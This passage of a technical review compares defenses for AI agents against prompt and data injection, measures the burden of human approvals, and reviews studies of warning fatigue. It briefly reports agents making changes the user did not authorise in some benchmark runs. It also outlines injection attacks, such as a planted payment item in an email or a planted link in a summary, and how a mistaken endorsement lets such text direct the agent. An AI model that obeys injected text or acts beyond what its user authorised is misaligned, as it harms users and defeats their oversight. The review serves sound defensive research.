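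Its own zero for unsafe data flows is also partly a matter of definition. In the tests, an unsafe data flow succeeds if the attacker's data reaches a privileged operation. The same condition triggers a DataGuard alert, which makes the attack count as a failure. If the labels are right and the software tracks them correctly, the result must be zero. The zero for prompt injection is more informative because it depends mainly on the separation of the two agents.

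Wu and colleagues faced the same difficulty but reported their results differently. They ran 1,598 attacks against an ordinary assistant, and 20.2 per cent succeeded. They give no success rate for IsolateGPT. Instead, they report that a permission request appeared in 7.6 per cent of the attacks (about 120), always with a warning, and that the outcome then depends on the user. This is more informative than reporting a zero success rate. Elsewhere they still assume a good reviewer, since they instruct testers repeating two of the case studies to deny the requests. The warning figure also covers only attacks, so it doesn't show how often a harmless request would carry the same warning.

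The scoring rule therefore assumes a reviewer who refuses every harmful request, however frequent or unclear the alerts are. The reviewer must also approve every harmless request for the agent to finish its tasks.

### How far the numbers carry over

The alert table covers one model. Its attack rates for the agent without alerts, 81.44 and 100 per cent, match the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o in the paper's fuller tables, in a version from November 2024. Kim and colleagues tested three other models from the same year, without giving alert counts for them. On AgentDojo, the agent without alerts did as follows:

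| Model | Tasks attacked by prompt injection | Tasks attacked by data injection | Tasks attacked by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.20% | 45.36% | 81.44% |
| GPT-4o mini | 44.33% | 52.58% | 63.92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.37% | 38.14% | 39.18% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.02% | 34.02% | 47.42% |

The bottom row of the alert table looks worst with GPT-4o. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the attacked task rate without any alerts was less than half as high. Nearly all of that improvement came from prompt injection, where the rate fell to about a sixth of the GPT-4o rate. The rate for data injection fell only from 45 to 38 per cent. This would fit with better training teaching models to ignore a stranger's commands, because a planted link contains no command. Newer models may well improve further on prompt injection, and the case for alerts would then depend more on data injection. Choi and colleagues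 found in 2026 that current agents still have the underlying weakness, which is that they do not isolate trusted data from untrusted data.

*AgentDojo* acknowledges that its attacks were also fairly simple. Better attacks would probably raise the rates for the agent without alerts and for IsolateGPT. They would affect Prompt Flow Integrity less, because its checks ignore the wording of the text.

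For their hand-written policy, Kim and colleagues chose the trusted Slack members and the user's lists of trusted senders and websites from names in the benchmark, to balance trusted and untrusted data across the tasks. This is sensible for a test that needs both kinds of data, but the number of alerts depends mainly on that balance, which they set themselves.

The shell test is too small to estimate the size of the effect precisely. The difference was 15 alerts across 19 tasks, most of which the authors wrote. Three more alerts would have lowered the reduction from 43 to 34 per cent, and one task changes any of the task percentages by more than five points.

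Neither benchmark can measure alert fatigue. The tasks are short, with about four tool calls each on AgentDojo and two on the shell tasks, and each starts afresh. Someone who gave an agent 20 AgentDojo tasks in a day would see about 30 alerts with Prompt Flow Integrity and 82 with an alert on every call. People would probably read the 30 more carefully, but an automated test cannot confirm this.

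A newer benchmark, AgentDyn, would be a harder test of Prompt Flow Integrity. *StepGuard* (2026) describes it as having longer workflows, in settings such as shopping and the code-hosting site GitHub, and it includes helpful instructions from third parties. Prompt Flow Integrity cannot follow an instruction from an untrusted source without asking the user. Its share of alerts could be quite different on AgentDyn, and more of them would be the risky kind in which one approval lets outside text direct the trusted agent.

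### The price of fewer alerts

An agent that does nothing is perfectly secure, so Kim and colleagues also report a secure utility rate, the share of user tasks that the agent completes while no attack succeeds. With GPT-4o, Prompt Flow Integrity scored 61.86 per cent on AgentDojo and 68.42 per cent on the shell tasks. The agent without alerts scored 12.37 per cent and zero, and IsolateGPT scored about 10 per cent on both. Kim and colleagues' recreation of f-secure LLM scored 40.21 and 10.53 per cent. Averaged over the four models, Prompt Flow Integrity scored 55.67 per cent on AgentDojo and 65.79 per cent on the shell tasks. The paper's introduction gives the last figure as 67.79, which doesn't match its table.

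Despite this improvement, Prompt Flow Integrity finished fewer tasks than the ordinary agent. If attacks are ignored, the ordinary agent finished 79 AgentDojo tasks and 17 shell tasks with GPT-4o, while Prompt Flow Integrity finished 60 and 13. A user who is not attacked therefore loses about a quarter of the tasks the ordinary agent could have finished. The other models also finished fewer tasks on both benchmarks with Prompt Flow Integrity.

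Misuse of data IDs caused more than half of the 108 failures that Kim and colleagues examined. In another 21.30 per cent, the trusted agent asked the untrusted agent a badly formed question, and in 5.56 per cent, data IDs disrupted the handling of trusted data. These are mostly failures of skill, and the researchers expect better instructions or additional training to reduce them. This is plausible, since the models had only a system prompt to explain the unfamiliar notation, but the paper doesn't test it.

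Kim and colleagues give no secure utility rate for every-call alerting, the design they set out to improve on. It is the ordinary agent with pauses added, so with a user who approved every harmless request it should finish the same 79 AgentDojo tasks and 17 shell tasks. Since their scoring counts no attack as successful against it, its secure utility rate would be 81.44 per cent on AgentDojo and 89.47 per cent on the shell tasks, well above Prompt Flow Integrity on both. By the paper's own measure, every-call alerting with a perfect reviewer is therefore the better design. The argument for Prompt Flow Integrity has to be that real reviewers are imperfect and that fewer, better-explained alerts help them, but the benchmark does not test either claim.

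Running the second agent also takes time and money. These are averages per task:

| | AgentDojo: ordinary agent | AgentDojo: Prompt Flow Integrity | AgentBench OS: ordinary agent | AgentBench OS: Prompt Flow Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 5.45 s | 8.91 s (+63%) | 3.15 s | 9.91 s (+215%) |
| Tokens (units of text processed) | 5,731 | 10,923 (+91%) | 3,308 | 11,709 (+254%) |
| Cost | 1.6 cents | 3.0 cents (+88%) | 0.8 cents | 2.9 cents (+277%) |

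The shell tasks cost relatively more because the trusted agent kept issuing commands after the untrusted agent failed to answer a question, whereas on AgentDojo it stopped then. Kim and colleagues suggest letting the untrusted agent return one of a few fixed error messages, so that the trusted agent could determine whether to try again.

Separation also makes IsolateGPT slower and more expensive to run. Wu and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 30 per cent for about three-quarters of their queries, and on a sample of the queries the system cost 1.85 times as much as an ordinary assistant. They granted all permissions automatically while timing the system, so their figures exclude the time a user would spend on permission requests.

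The time users spend on alerts may matter more to them than computing time. On AgentDojo, Prompt Flow Integrity adds about 3.5 seconds of computing per task and avoids 2.6 alerts, so it saves time overall if the user spends more than about 1.3 seconds on each alert. Reading an alert takes longer than that. On the shell tasks, it adds 6.8 seconds and avoids 0.8 alerts, so it saves time only if the user spends more than about 8.6 seconds on each alert, which is longer than many people would spend on a short command. These figures are rough because they treat all alerts as equally quick to answer, while an alert that shows a whole article summary with its sources takes longer to read than one that shows a search term.

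## Benchmark counts of human approvals needed to finish tasks

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) counts only the approvals an agent needs to finish a task, whereas Kim and colleagues counted every alert their software raised, whether or not the agent finished the task. With OpenAI's GPT-5, the agent built by Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues needed about 7 approvals in total across the AgentDojo tasks it completed, while an agent that asks before every consequential action needed 52. Both totals are far below the alert counts Kim and colleagues reported on the same benchmark, but much of that gap comes from the different counting rules.

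### Labels for trust and for permitted readers

The Microsoft team behind this work builds on its earlier system, FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Like Prompt Flow Integrity, FIDES labels each piece of data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U). It also records who may read the data, such as the sender and recipients of an email.

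When an agent combines two pieces of data *x* and *y* into a new piece *z*, the software computes the new label with an operation called a join:

$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y$$

The join is the least restrictive label that still respects both originals. For trust, anything that mixes trusted and untrusted data becomes untrusted. For readers, only people who may read both originals may read the result:

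$$T \sqcup U = U \qquad\qquad \{Alice, Ben, Carol\} \sqcup \{Ben, Carol, Dan\} = \{Ben, Carol\}$$

The software labels anything a language model writes with the join of the labels on everything in the model's context, so one stranger's article makes all the model's later output untrusted.

### Two policies for tool calls

A policy called "trusted action" permits a call if the agent decided on it in a trusted context, and if the arguments that need to be trusted are. A policy called "permitted flow" permits the agent to send data if every recipient may already read it. With *S* as the data's permitted readers and *R* as the recipients, the condition is

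$$R \subseteq S$$

Kolluri and colleagues apply the "trusted action" policy to tools with consequences, such as a bank transfer, and always allow harmless tools. A tool that sends data out needs to satisfy only one of the two policies. If the context is trusted, the user presumably meant to share the information, so the agent may send a medical letter to an insurer not on the letter's list of readers. If the context is untrusted, the agent can send the letter only to people already allowed to read it, so an injected instruction cannot leak it.

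These policies give a different result in the news task. Anyone may read public news, so "permitted flow" lets the agent email the summary to Alice, including the planted link, without asking the user. DataGuard would have paused at that step. Costa and colleagues' test policy is stricter about Slack messages that contain web addresses, but they excluded attacks that changed only the wording of a text from their count of successful attacks. A system with these policies can therefore ask the user less often partly because it doesn't try to stop some of the attacks that Kim and colleagues counted.

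### How CaMeL and FIDES keep untrusted results in variables

An agent that reads one untrusted email early in a task would fail every later "trusted action" check. CaMeL (from Google DeepMind) and FIDES avoid this by storing untrusted results in variables, much as Prompt Flow Integrity uses data IDs.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL as a system in which a privileged model reads the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program in restricted Python. For the news task, the program would search the web, pass the results to a second model to summarise, and mail the summary to Alice. The second model is quarantined, meaning it has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and stores each value with a record of where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the arguments and returns "allow" or "deny".

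CaMeL generates its program before any tool runs, so its plan cannot depend on what a tool returns. This lets software inspect the plan in advance, and Nikolaou and colleagues add that inspection. In their example, a security team's rules require human approval before an agent cuts a computer off from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only on reaching that step, perhaps after a long investigation. Their extension detects it before the first tool call and prompts the planner to add the approval.

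FIDES plans one step at a time and hides a result in a variable only if reading that result would make the context's label more restrictive. If the planner needs a variable's contents, it can have a quarantined model extract the needed information into another variable, or it can inspect the variable itself. Inspection puts the full text in the planner's context and makes that context untrusted, so every later call that requires a trusted context fails its check.

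Costa and colleagues also describe a compromise in which the planner reads only a yes-or-no answer from the quarantined model. For example, a user might ask the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. If the quarantined model answers yes, a second query extracts the date and guests into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool. An attacker can influence the decision by only a single bit, and a policy may accept that risk without asking the user. Prompt Flow Integrity would ask the user before letting untrusted data decide the next step. Costa and colleagues left the restriction on answer types out of their experiments because few AgentDojo tasks needed it.

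When a call failed a check, the original FIDES blocked it and told the planner, with no option for a human to overrule the decision. Kolluri and colleagues added that option.

### Human-in-the-loop load and TCR@k

Write *τ_i* for the sequence of tool calls the agent makes in task *i*, and *v(τ_i)* for the number of those calls that fail the policy check. Each one costs a human approval. Human-in-the-loop load adds them up over the tasks the agent completes:

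$$\text{load} = \sum_{i \text{ completed}} v(\tau_i)$$

TCR@k, the task completion rate with at most *k* approvals per task, is the share of all *n* tasks that the agent completes within that budget:

$$\text{TCR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\,\bigl|\{\, i : i \text{ completed and } v(\tau_i) \le k \,\}\bigr|$$

Here is an invented set of five tasks:

| Task | Completed? | Calls that fail the check |
|---|---|---|
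| Look up a meeting | Yes | 0 |
| Email a summary | Yes | 1 |
| Pay a bill described in a file | Yes | 1 |
| Work through a to-do list | Yes | 4 |
| Plan a trip | No | 6 |

The load is 0 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, since the failed trip doesn't count. TCR@0 is 20 per cent, TCR@1 is 60 per cent, and TCR@4 is 80 per cent. TCR@∞, which allows unlimited approvals, is also 80 per cent.

A completed task that needed four approvals is missing from TCR@0, TCR@1, TCR@2 and TCR@3, so the load also follows from the completion rates:

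$$\text{load} = n \sum_{k \ge 0} \bigl(\text{TCR@}\infty - \text{TCR@}k\bigr)$$

In the example, this gives 5 × (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 6.

Kolluri and colleagues exclude failed tasks because the agent usually kept repeating calls that failed the check, and they expect a person would notice and stop it. A person might, but only after seeing several requests. The exclusion also lowers the load of an agent that completes fewer tasks, and an agent that completed none would have a perfect load of zero. TCR@k avoids this problem by dividing by all the tasks.

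On AgentDojo, the runs contain no attacks, and the calculation assumes that the human approves every request.

### Comparing agents at the same number of approvals

Kolluri and colleagues cite earlier papers in which flow control reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30 per cent, although *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance there as comparable. Kolluri and colleagues argue that the earlier papers tested the agents under unequal conditions. The defended agent had to finish without human approvals (TCR@0), because the software blocked any call that failed a check. The undefended agent could make any call, as if a human had approved each one (TCR@∞).

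In the FIDES paper's results with OpenAI's o3-mini, FIDES completed more tasks than the undefended agent when both had the same approval limit. It led by 50.1 to 24.3 per cent with no approvals and by 64.3 to 62.5 per cent with unlimited approvals. Comparing FIDES without approvals to the undefended agent with unlimited approvals would instead put FIDES about 12 points behind.

The argument holds only if an undefended agent would otherwise ask a human for approval. GitHub Copilot's chat in the Visual Studio Code editor does ask, requiring approval for every tool call except reads. Someone who runs an agent with no approvals gets the higher completion rate without interruptions and accepts the risk of attack. For that user, the original comparison fairly shows how much flow control lowers the completion rate.

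### PRUDENTIA

FIDES requires extra human approvals because its planner has no information about the policies. The planner may open a variable needlessly and then have its next call fail. Kolluri and colleagues built PRUDENTIA on top of FIDES to avoid this. The enforcement code stays the same, and most of the changes are instructions and examples for the planner.

PRUDENTIA's planner has access to the label of its own context and the policy of each tool. Before opening a variable, it has to call a planning tool, giving its reason for needing the contents and listing the calls it expects to make next. It can then open the variable and accept an untrusted context, which is fine if no consequential call will follow, or it can ask the user to endorse the data, which relabels the text as trusted and leaves the context trusted.

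The planner decides which endorsements to request, so a poor planner can request ones it doesn't need. An attacker cannot use hidden text to prevent these requests, because the planner has not yet read that text when it decides. Ordinary code also still checks every later call.

### One endorsement or ten approvals

Kolluri and colleagues illustrate endorsement with a harmless but untrusted email that contains a to-do list of ten items, each requiring a consequential tool call. If the planner opens the email without endorsement, the context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve all ten calls. If the user endorses the email first, that one approval lets the agent carry out all ten without asking again.

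The saving depends on how many calls follow. With one item on the list, endorsement saves nothing. With none, it adds an interruption.

Suppose an attacker wrote the email and added an eleventh item telling the agent to pay an invoice. With separate approvals, the user sees a payment request with an amount and a payee. Approving it by mistake allows only that payment, and a second fraudulent payment would need another mistaken approval. Endorsement has the same drawback as approving an installation guide in Prompt Flow Integrity. If the user misses the added line, the agent can make that payment and any others requested in the email without asking the user again.

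A mistaken endorsement also weakens the protection of secrets. A sending tool needs to satisfy only one of the two policies, "trusted action" or "permitted flow", and it satisfies the first in a trusted context. The endorsed email could therefore instruct the agent to send private files to a stranger, and "permitted flow" would no longer prevent it. Endorsing a malicious email thus has much the same effect as relabeling private data as public, which Kolluri and colleagues decided not to let users do because whether it is appropriate depends on the situation and is better judged one call at a time.

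Kolluri and colleagues' benchmark counts an endorsement and a single approval as one interruption each, although the user is agreeing to different things. An approval request shows the action itself, whereas to endorse a text, the user must predict what it will make the agent do. One careful reading of an email may still be better than ten hurried approvals, but the researchers did not test either request with people, and they leave interface design to future work.

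### Results by model

Kolluri and colleagues ran four agents on AgentDojo five times each. The Basic agent requests approval for every consequential call. "Basic with checks" is the same agent, but it requests approval only when a call fails the policy. FIDES and PRUDENTIA add variables. These are the average loads:

| Model | Basic | Basic with checks | FIDES | PRUDENTIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.4 | 39.4 | 7.8 | 23.8 |
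| o3-mini | 48.2 | 32.4 | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| o4-mini | 48.6 | 34.6 | 36.8 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | 52.0 | 40.4 | 41.3 | 7.3 |

And these are the completion rates with no approvals, followed by the rates with unlimited approvals:

| Model | Basic | Basic with checks | FIDES | PRUDENTIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% / 72.2% | 38.4% / 72.2% | 50.3% / 56.3% | 42.5% / 61.4% |
| o3-mini | 24.3% / 62.5% | 35.5% / 62.5% | 50.1% / 64.3% | 59.1% / 69.8% |
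| o4-mini | 32.8% / 70.1% | 42.5% / 70.1% | 53.2% / 75.7% | 59.4% / 73.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.1% / 72.3% | 43.4% / 72.3% | 57.1% / 78.9% | 72.7% / 80.0% |

The best-supported finding is that adding checks to the Basic agent reduced the number of human approvals by a factor of up to 1.5. Both versions have the same completion rate for every model, which suggests that the researchers scored the same runs under two rules. If so, the agent behaved identically in both, and the whole reduction comes from skipping approvals that the policy makes unnecessary.

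The comparison between PRUDENTIA and FIDES depends heavily on the model. The paper's headline figures for PRUDENTIA are a load up to 1.9 times lower, with o4-mini, and a TCR@0 up to 9 percentage points higher (given as 9 per cent), with o3-mini. These exclude the best and worst results, which are in the appendix. With GPT-5, PRUDENTIA's load was 5.7 times lower and its TCR@0 15.6 points higher. With GPT-4o, its load was three times higher and its TCR@0 7.8 points lower. Kolluri and colleagues focus on reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, because they handle variables and policies better. GPT-4o is the only one of the four models that isn't a reasoning model.

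FIDES shows why a total can mislead. With o4-mini and GPT-5, its load was slightly higher than that of the Basic agent with checks, even though it finished many more tasks without any approval. A few tasks with many approvals kept the total high. With GPT-5, 2.4 per cent of all tasks needed five or more. PRUDENTIA nearly eliminated such cases, and 79.5 of the 80.0 per cent of tasks it completed with GPT-5 needed at most one approval. This is the result one would expect if endorsement was replacing strings of approvals. (The printed completion rates for that row imply a load of at least 8.5 on 97 tasks, so the 7.3 is slightly off, but the difference is too small to matter here.)

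### Results by task suite

The effect also differs for tasks in which the agent's next step depends on what it reads. Costa and colleagues call these tasks data-dependent, and they are common in AgentDojo's banking and Slack suites. The completion rates below come from Costa and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, in which the software blocked failed calls without asking anyone. Kolluri and colleagues estimated the costs per task, in US cents, for the same model.

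| Suite | Data-dependent tasks | Basic, no checks | Basic, failed calls blocked | FIDES, failed calls blocked | Cost of FIDES | Cost of PRUDENTIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 43.8% | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| Slack | 42.9% | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| Travel | 10.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| Workspace | 5.0% | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 1.7 | 3.9 |

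Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the policy blocks the payment, as intended. Human approval or endorsement is most useful in these tasks. The travel suite is the exception, because many of its tools may run in an untrusted context as long as they leak no data. The Basic agent's performance did not drop there, but FIDES did worse because GPT-4o made mistakes with variables.

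Kolluri and colleagues report that, without flow control, the Slack suite needs far more approvals per completed task than the other suites, and that PRUDENTIA's improvement is especially large there. On data-dependent tasks, PRUDENTIA reduced the approval load by up to 2.5 times. But it costs about twice as much to run as FIDES, and with GPT-4o it interrupts users more often than FIDES does.

### Why the load on WASP is zero

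WASP, a benchmark for web-browsing agents, plants attacks in posts on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. Kolluri and colleagues ran 84 test cases with each of four models. The Basic agent needed between 1.00 and 3.65 approvals on average, depending on the model and the site, because almost every click counts as a consequential action. PRUDENTIA needed no approvals, and no attack succeeded.

The count of zero approvals is little evidence of how well PRUDENTIA plans, because the user only asks the agent to post a comment or upvote a post, and neither requires reading what strangers wrote. The researchers labelled buttons and text boxes as trusted and hid the posts in variables, so the agent could finish without opening one. They note that FIDES achieves similar results. Replying to the substance of a post would be a harder task.

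Attacks diverted the Basic agent in 14.6 to 61.1 per cent of WASP cases, presumably with no human refusing harmful calls. On AgentDojo, the same paper counts no successful attacks against the Basic agent, because it assumes that a human would refuse such calls.

### Comparing confirmations with an expert's

Asking for few approvals is good only if the approvals the agent skips are unnecessary. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RTBAS* by comparing their system's requests with the judgement of a human expert, whom they call the oracle.

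RTBAS divides a single context into labelled regions. Before each step, a screener picks the regions that matter for that step. One version uses a second language model as the screener, and another uses a small network that measures how strongly the output depends on each region. The software joins the labels of the chosen regions and hides any region whose label is more restrictive than the joined label. If the joined label fails the tool's policy, the software asks the user for approval. If the screener chooses badly, it can cause a needless request or hide something useful, but the hidden text cannot influence the call.

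Zhong and colleagues wrote 37 tasks about payments, flights and shopping, in which the agent has access to private data such as card numbers. The published error rates correspond to these numbers of tasks:

| Design | Needless request | Missing request |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about every call | 11 | 0 |
| Hide all private data and never ask | 0 | 19 |
| RTBAS with a language model | 3 | 4 |
| RTBAS with a small network | 6 | 4 |

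The paper swaps the definitions of its two error rates, but its discussion of the results shows which is which. When RTBAS fails to ask the user for approval, nothing leaks, because it hides the private data and carries on. It might then try to book a flight without the card number.

The better version of RTBAS removed 8 of the 11 needless requests but failed to make 4 that were needed. RTBAS also tells the user what kinds of private data a call would reveal, but this version named exactly the right kinds only 70 per cent of the time. This limitation matters because someone who is happy to share a card number with an airline might not want to share a social security number.

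Zhong and colleagues report results for two extremes instead of assuming a perfect user. The two versions complete 40 and 43 per cent of tasks if the user refuses every request, and 83 and 75 per cent if the user allows every request. An agent that asks about every call completes no tasks if the user always refuses and 91 per cent if the user always allows, although the paper also gives the latter figure as 83 per cent.

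On AgentDojo, by contrast, the software skipped any call that failed the policy instead of asking the user to approve it, so the completion rates correspond to TCR@0. The rates fell to 22 and 33 per cent on the Slack tasks.

### Asking because the prompt says so

Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that flow control cannot catch an agent that misunderstands its user. In an example from *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a user asks an agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but the thread contains two emails with that subject. An agent that guesses may send the wrong one, even with no attacker involved.

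The paper counts any change that the user's request did not authorise as collateral damage. Across 11 models and 201 office tasks, 15.2 per cent of runs caused some. To reduce this, the researchers tried adding an instruction to the system prompt for 115 of the riskier tasks. It told the agent to stop and ask before contacting anyone outside the organisation or changing something the user had not named.

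| Model | Runs with collateral damage, before and after | Goals met, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.3% → 5.2% | 95.7% → 79.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25.2% → 12.2% | 93.9% → 80.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 24.3% → 7.0% | 97.4% → 84.3% |

Collateral damage fell by 52 to 71 per cent, and the share of goals the agents met fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. Some damage remained because a model can ignore the instruction, whereas a policy check in code runs every time. A milder instruction, to list all planned changes before making them, lowered the share of goals met by at most 7 points, but clearly reduced the damage for only one of the three models.

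The drop in goals met is hard to interpret. The benchmark doesn't simulate a user who answers, so an agent that asks a sensible question on a clear task can fail because nobody replies. If a real user replied, the agent could meet some of those goals. But 45 of the 115 tasks are ambiguous and have no goal, so they automatically count as met. The losses all fall on the other 70 tasks, where they amount to between 21 and 27 per cent. The paper measures what asking achieves, but it doesn't report how many questions the agents asked, so the burden on the user is unknown.

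### Which totals can be compared

Kim and colleagues counted 399 alerts on AgentDojo from a GPT-4o agent that asks the user before acting. Kolluri and colleagues counted 59.4 approvals, about a seventh as many, on the same benchmark and model for what sounds like the same design. Kim and colleagues included every tool call in every task, while Kolluri and colleagues included only consequential calls in completed tasks.

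For the same reason, 144 alerts for Prompt Flow Integrity and a load of 7.8 for FIDES do not show that Prompt Flow Integrity interrupts people 18 times as often. Prompt Flow Integrity also checks final answers, which the Microsoft systems treat as harmless. In one run that Kolluri and colleagues publish, the user asks for a password reset link. The mailbox holds one email from the service's own domain and one from a similar-looking AOL address. PRUDENTIA opens the email from the service's domain, gives the user the link and records zero interventions. Prompt Flow Integrity would have paused before showing a link from an untrusted email.

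Percentage reductions have the same problem, because each paper uses its own baseline. The safest comparisons are between designs that the same team tested under the same policy.

All of these counts also rely on assumptions about how the human behaves. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approvals are a formality, an agent is more autonomous in practice than its policy specifies. It recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal, and testing reviewers with planted errors. None of the benchmarks below measures any of this.

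| Work | What counts as an interruption | Which runs count | What the human is assumed to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | An alert before a tool call or, in their own design, a final answer | All tasks, finished or not | Refuses every attack |
| Costa and colleagues | Nothing, since the software blocks failed calls | All tasks, with and without attacks | Plays no part |
| Kolluri and colleagues, AgentDojo | A consequential call that needs approval, or an endorsement | Completed tasks without attacks | Approves everything harmless and refuses every attack |
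| Kolluri and colleagues, WASP | The same, for actions in a browser | Test cases with planted attacks | Presumably approves everything |
| Zhong and colleagues, AgentDojo | Nothing, since the software skips failed calls | All tasks, with and without attacks | Plays no part |
| Zhong and colleagues, private data | A request, which they compare with an expert's decision | 37 tasks without attacks | Refuses everything, or allows everything |
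| *Task Success Is Not Enough* | A question from the agent, which the paper does not count | 115 tasks without attacks | Never answers |

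## Experiments with people who review agent actions

The benchmark counts assume that users refuse every attack. In the experiments below, people who reviewed an agent's actions refused between 14 and 76 per cent of those they should have refused. The differences between experiments suggest when people pay attention to an alert.

### How the response to a repeated warning weakens

In *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) define habituation as a decreased response to a repeated warning. Habituation is one way alert fatigue can arise, and researchers studied it in ordinary computer security long before agents existed.

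In 2014, Anderson, Vance and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to track people's brain activity as they repeatedly viewed the same images of security warnings and ordinary software. Activity in the visual processing centres fell sharply for both, but more steeply for the warnings. The researchers concluded that habituation follows from how the brain works and isn't a sign of laziness or carelessness. A second fMRI study found a dramatic drop in activity after only the second exposure to a warning, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (2015).

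That second study, *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015), also tested a remedy, the polymorphic warning, which changes its appearance each time it is shown. People habituated to it substantially less than to a conventional warning, both in the brain scans and in a separate experiment that tracked mouse movements.

Less activity in the visual centres doesn't prove that people make worse decisions. *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) provides better evidence on decisions, from a three-week study of people who saw privacy warnings as they installed apps on their phones. Participants heeded the warnings substantially less as the weeks passed, but adherence fell much more slowly among those who saw polymorphic warnings and was still high at the end. The paper's laboratory experiment also found that attention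 recovered at least partly between workdays.

Each of the agent experiments described below took place in a single session. An experiment by Vance and colleagues gives some reason to trust such short studies, since habituation followed the same pattern over a five-day working week as within one session.

A 2012 study of Android phones by Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that few users paid attention to or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) cite the study in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*.

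### Browser warnings that most people heed

It would be easy to conclude that security warnings are useless, and many security experts did. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, tested this belief on 25.4 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome showed to people during normal browsing in the spring and early summer of 2013. They measured the click-through rate, the share of warnings that users dismissed to continue to the site:

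| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake built to steal passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser cannot verify the site's identity (SSL) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

For five of the six warnings, most people turned back.

These browser warnings differ from an agent's alerts in ways that probably matter. Google's list of malicious sites contains very few errors, so a malware warning is nearly always right. Identity warnings, most of which Chrome users dismissed, are often false alarms caused by badly configured servers. Browser warnings are also rare. The Chrome figures work out to an average of about three malware warnings in five weeks for each browser that showed any. Alerting on every call raised about four alerts per AgentDojo task, all of which are false alarms when nobody is attacking the user.

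Akhawe and Felt also found signs of fatigue. In Chrome, the most common identity error made up 56 per cent of those warnings, and users clicked through it 81.8 per cent of the time. For expired certificates, which were less than a third as common, the rate was 57.4 per cent. Users also dismissed the common error faster. About half of these click-throughs came within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Fatigue would explain this, but so would repeat visits, because Chrome did not remember a user's earlier decision and someone who rightly trusted a site with a faulty certificate had to dismiss the same warning every time.

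They found that requiring more clicks did little to deter people. Of the Firefox users who had clicked twice to get past an identity warning, 84 per cent clicked a third time. People also rarely opened extra information, clicking Chrome's "Help me understand" link on only 1.6 per cent of identity warnings. The type of error affected users' decisions in Chrome, which described it in the main text of the warning, but hardly affected them in Firefox, which described it in a later dialog. Most users would therefore probably ignore the expandable panel of reasons that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends for agent alerts.

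### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest experiment so far on how well people review an agent's commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what it told them was a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

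The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6 per cent. An automated reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' catch rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

With this many testers, the sampling error is only about two percentage points either way, but the study's design leaves more room for doubt. Anthropic sells the automated reviewer and published the result to explain why it was making that reviewer the default. It hasn't released the list of commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing of their own to lose. Each saw only one dangerous prompt, so the study can't show whether someone who missed one would catch the next. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands,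 so some of the 143 refusals may have come from general caution.

The fall from 17 to 5 per cent looks like habituation, but the two figures come from different people, because each tester faced the dangerous prompt once, either early or late. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised session length or the position of the dangerous prompt. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start, because someone who approves everything at a glance gets through more prompts in an hour.

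An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose careful testers catch 40 per cent of dangerous commands and hasty ones catch 2 per cent, and nobody ever tires. If careful testers make up 40 per cent of those tested early and 8 per cent of those tested late, the catch rates are

$$0.40 \times 0.40 + 0.60 \times 0.02 \approx 17\% \qquad\qquad 0.08 \times 0.40 + 0.92 \times 0.02 \approx 5\%$$

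which matches the published fall without any fatigue. The true explanation is probably a mixture, given how consistently the older research finds habituation. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to give every tester the same number of prompts and choose the position of the dangerous one at random.

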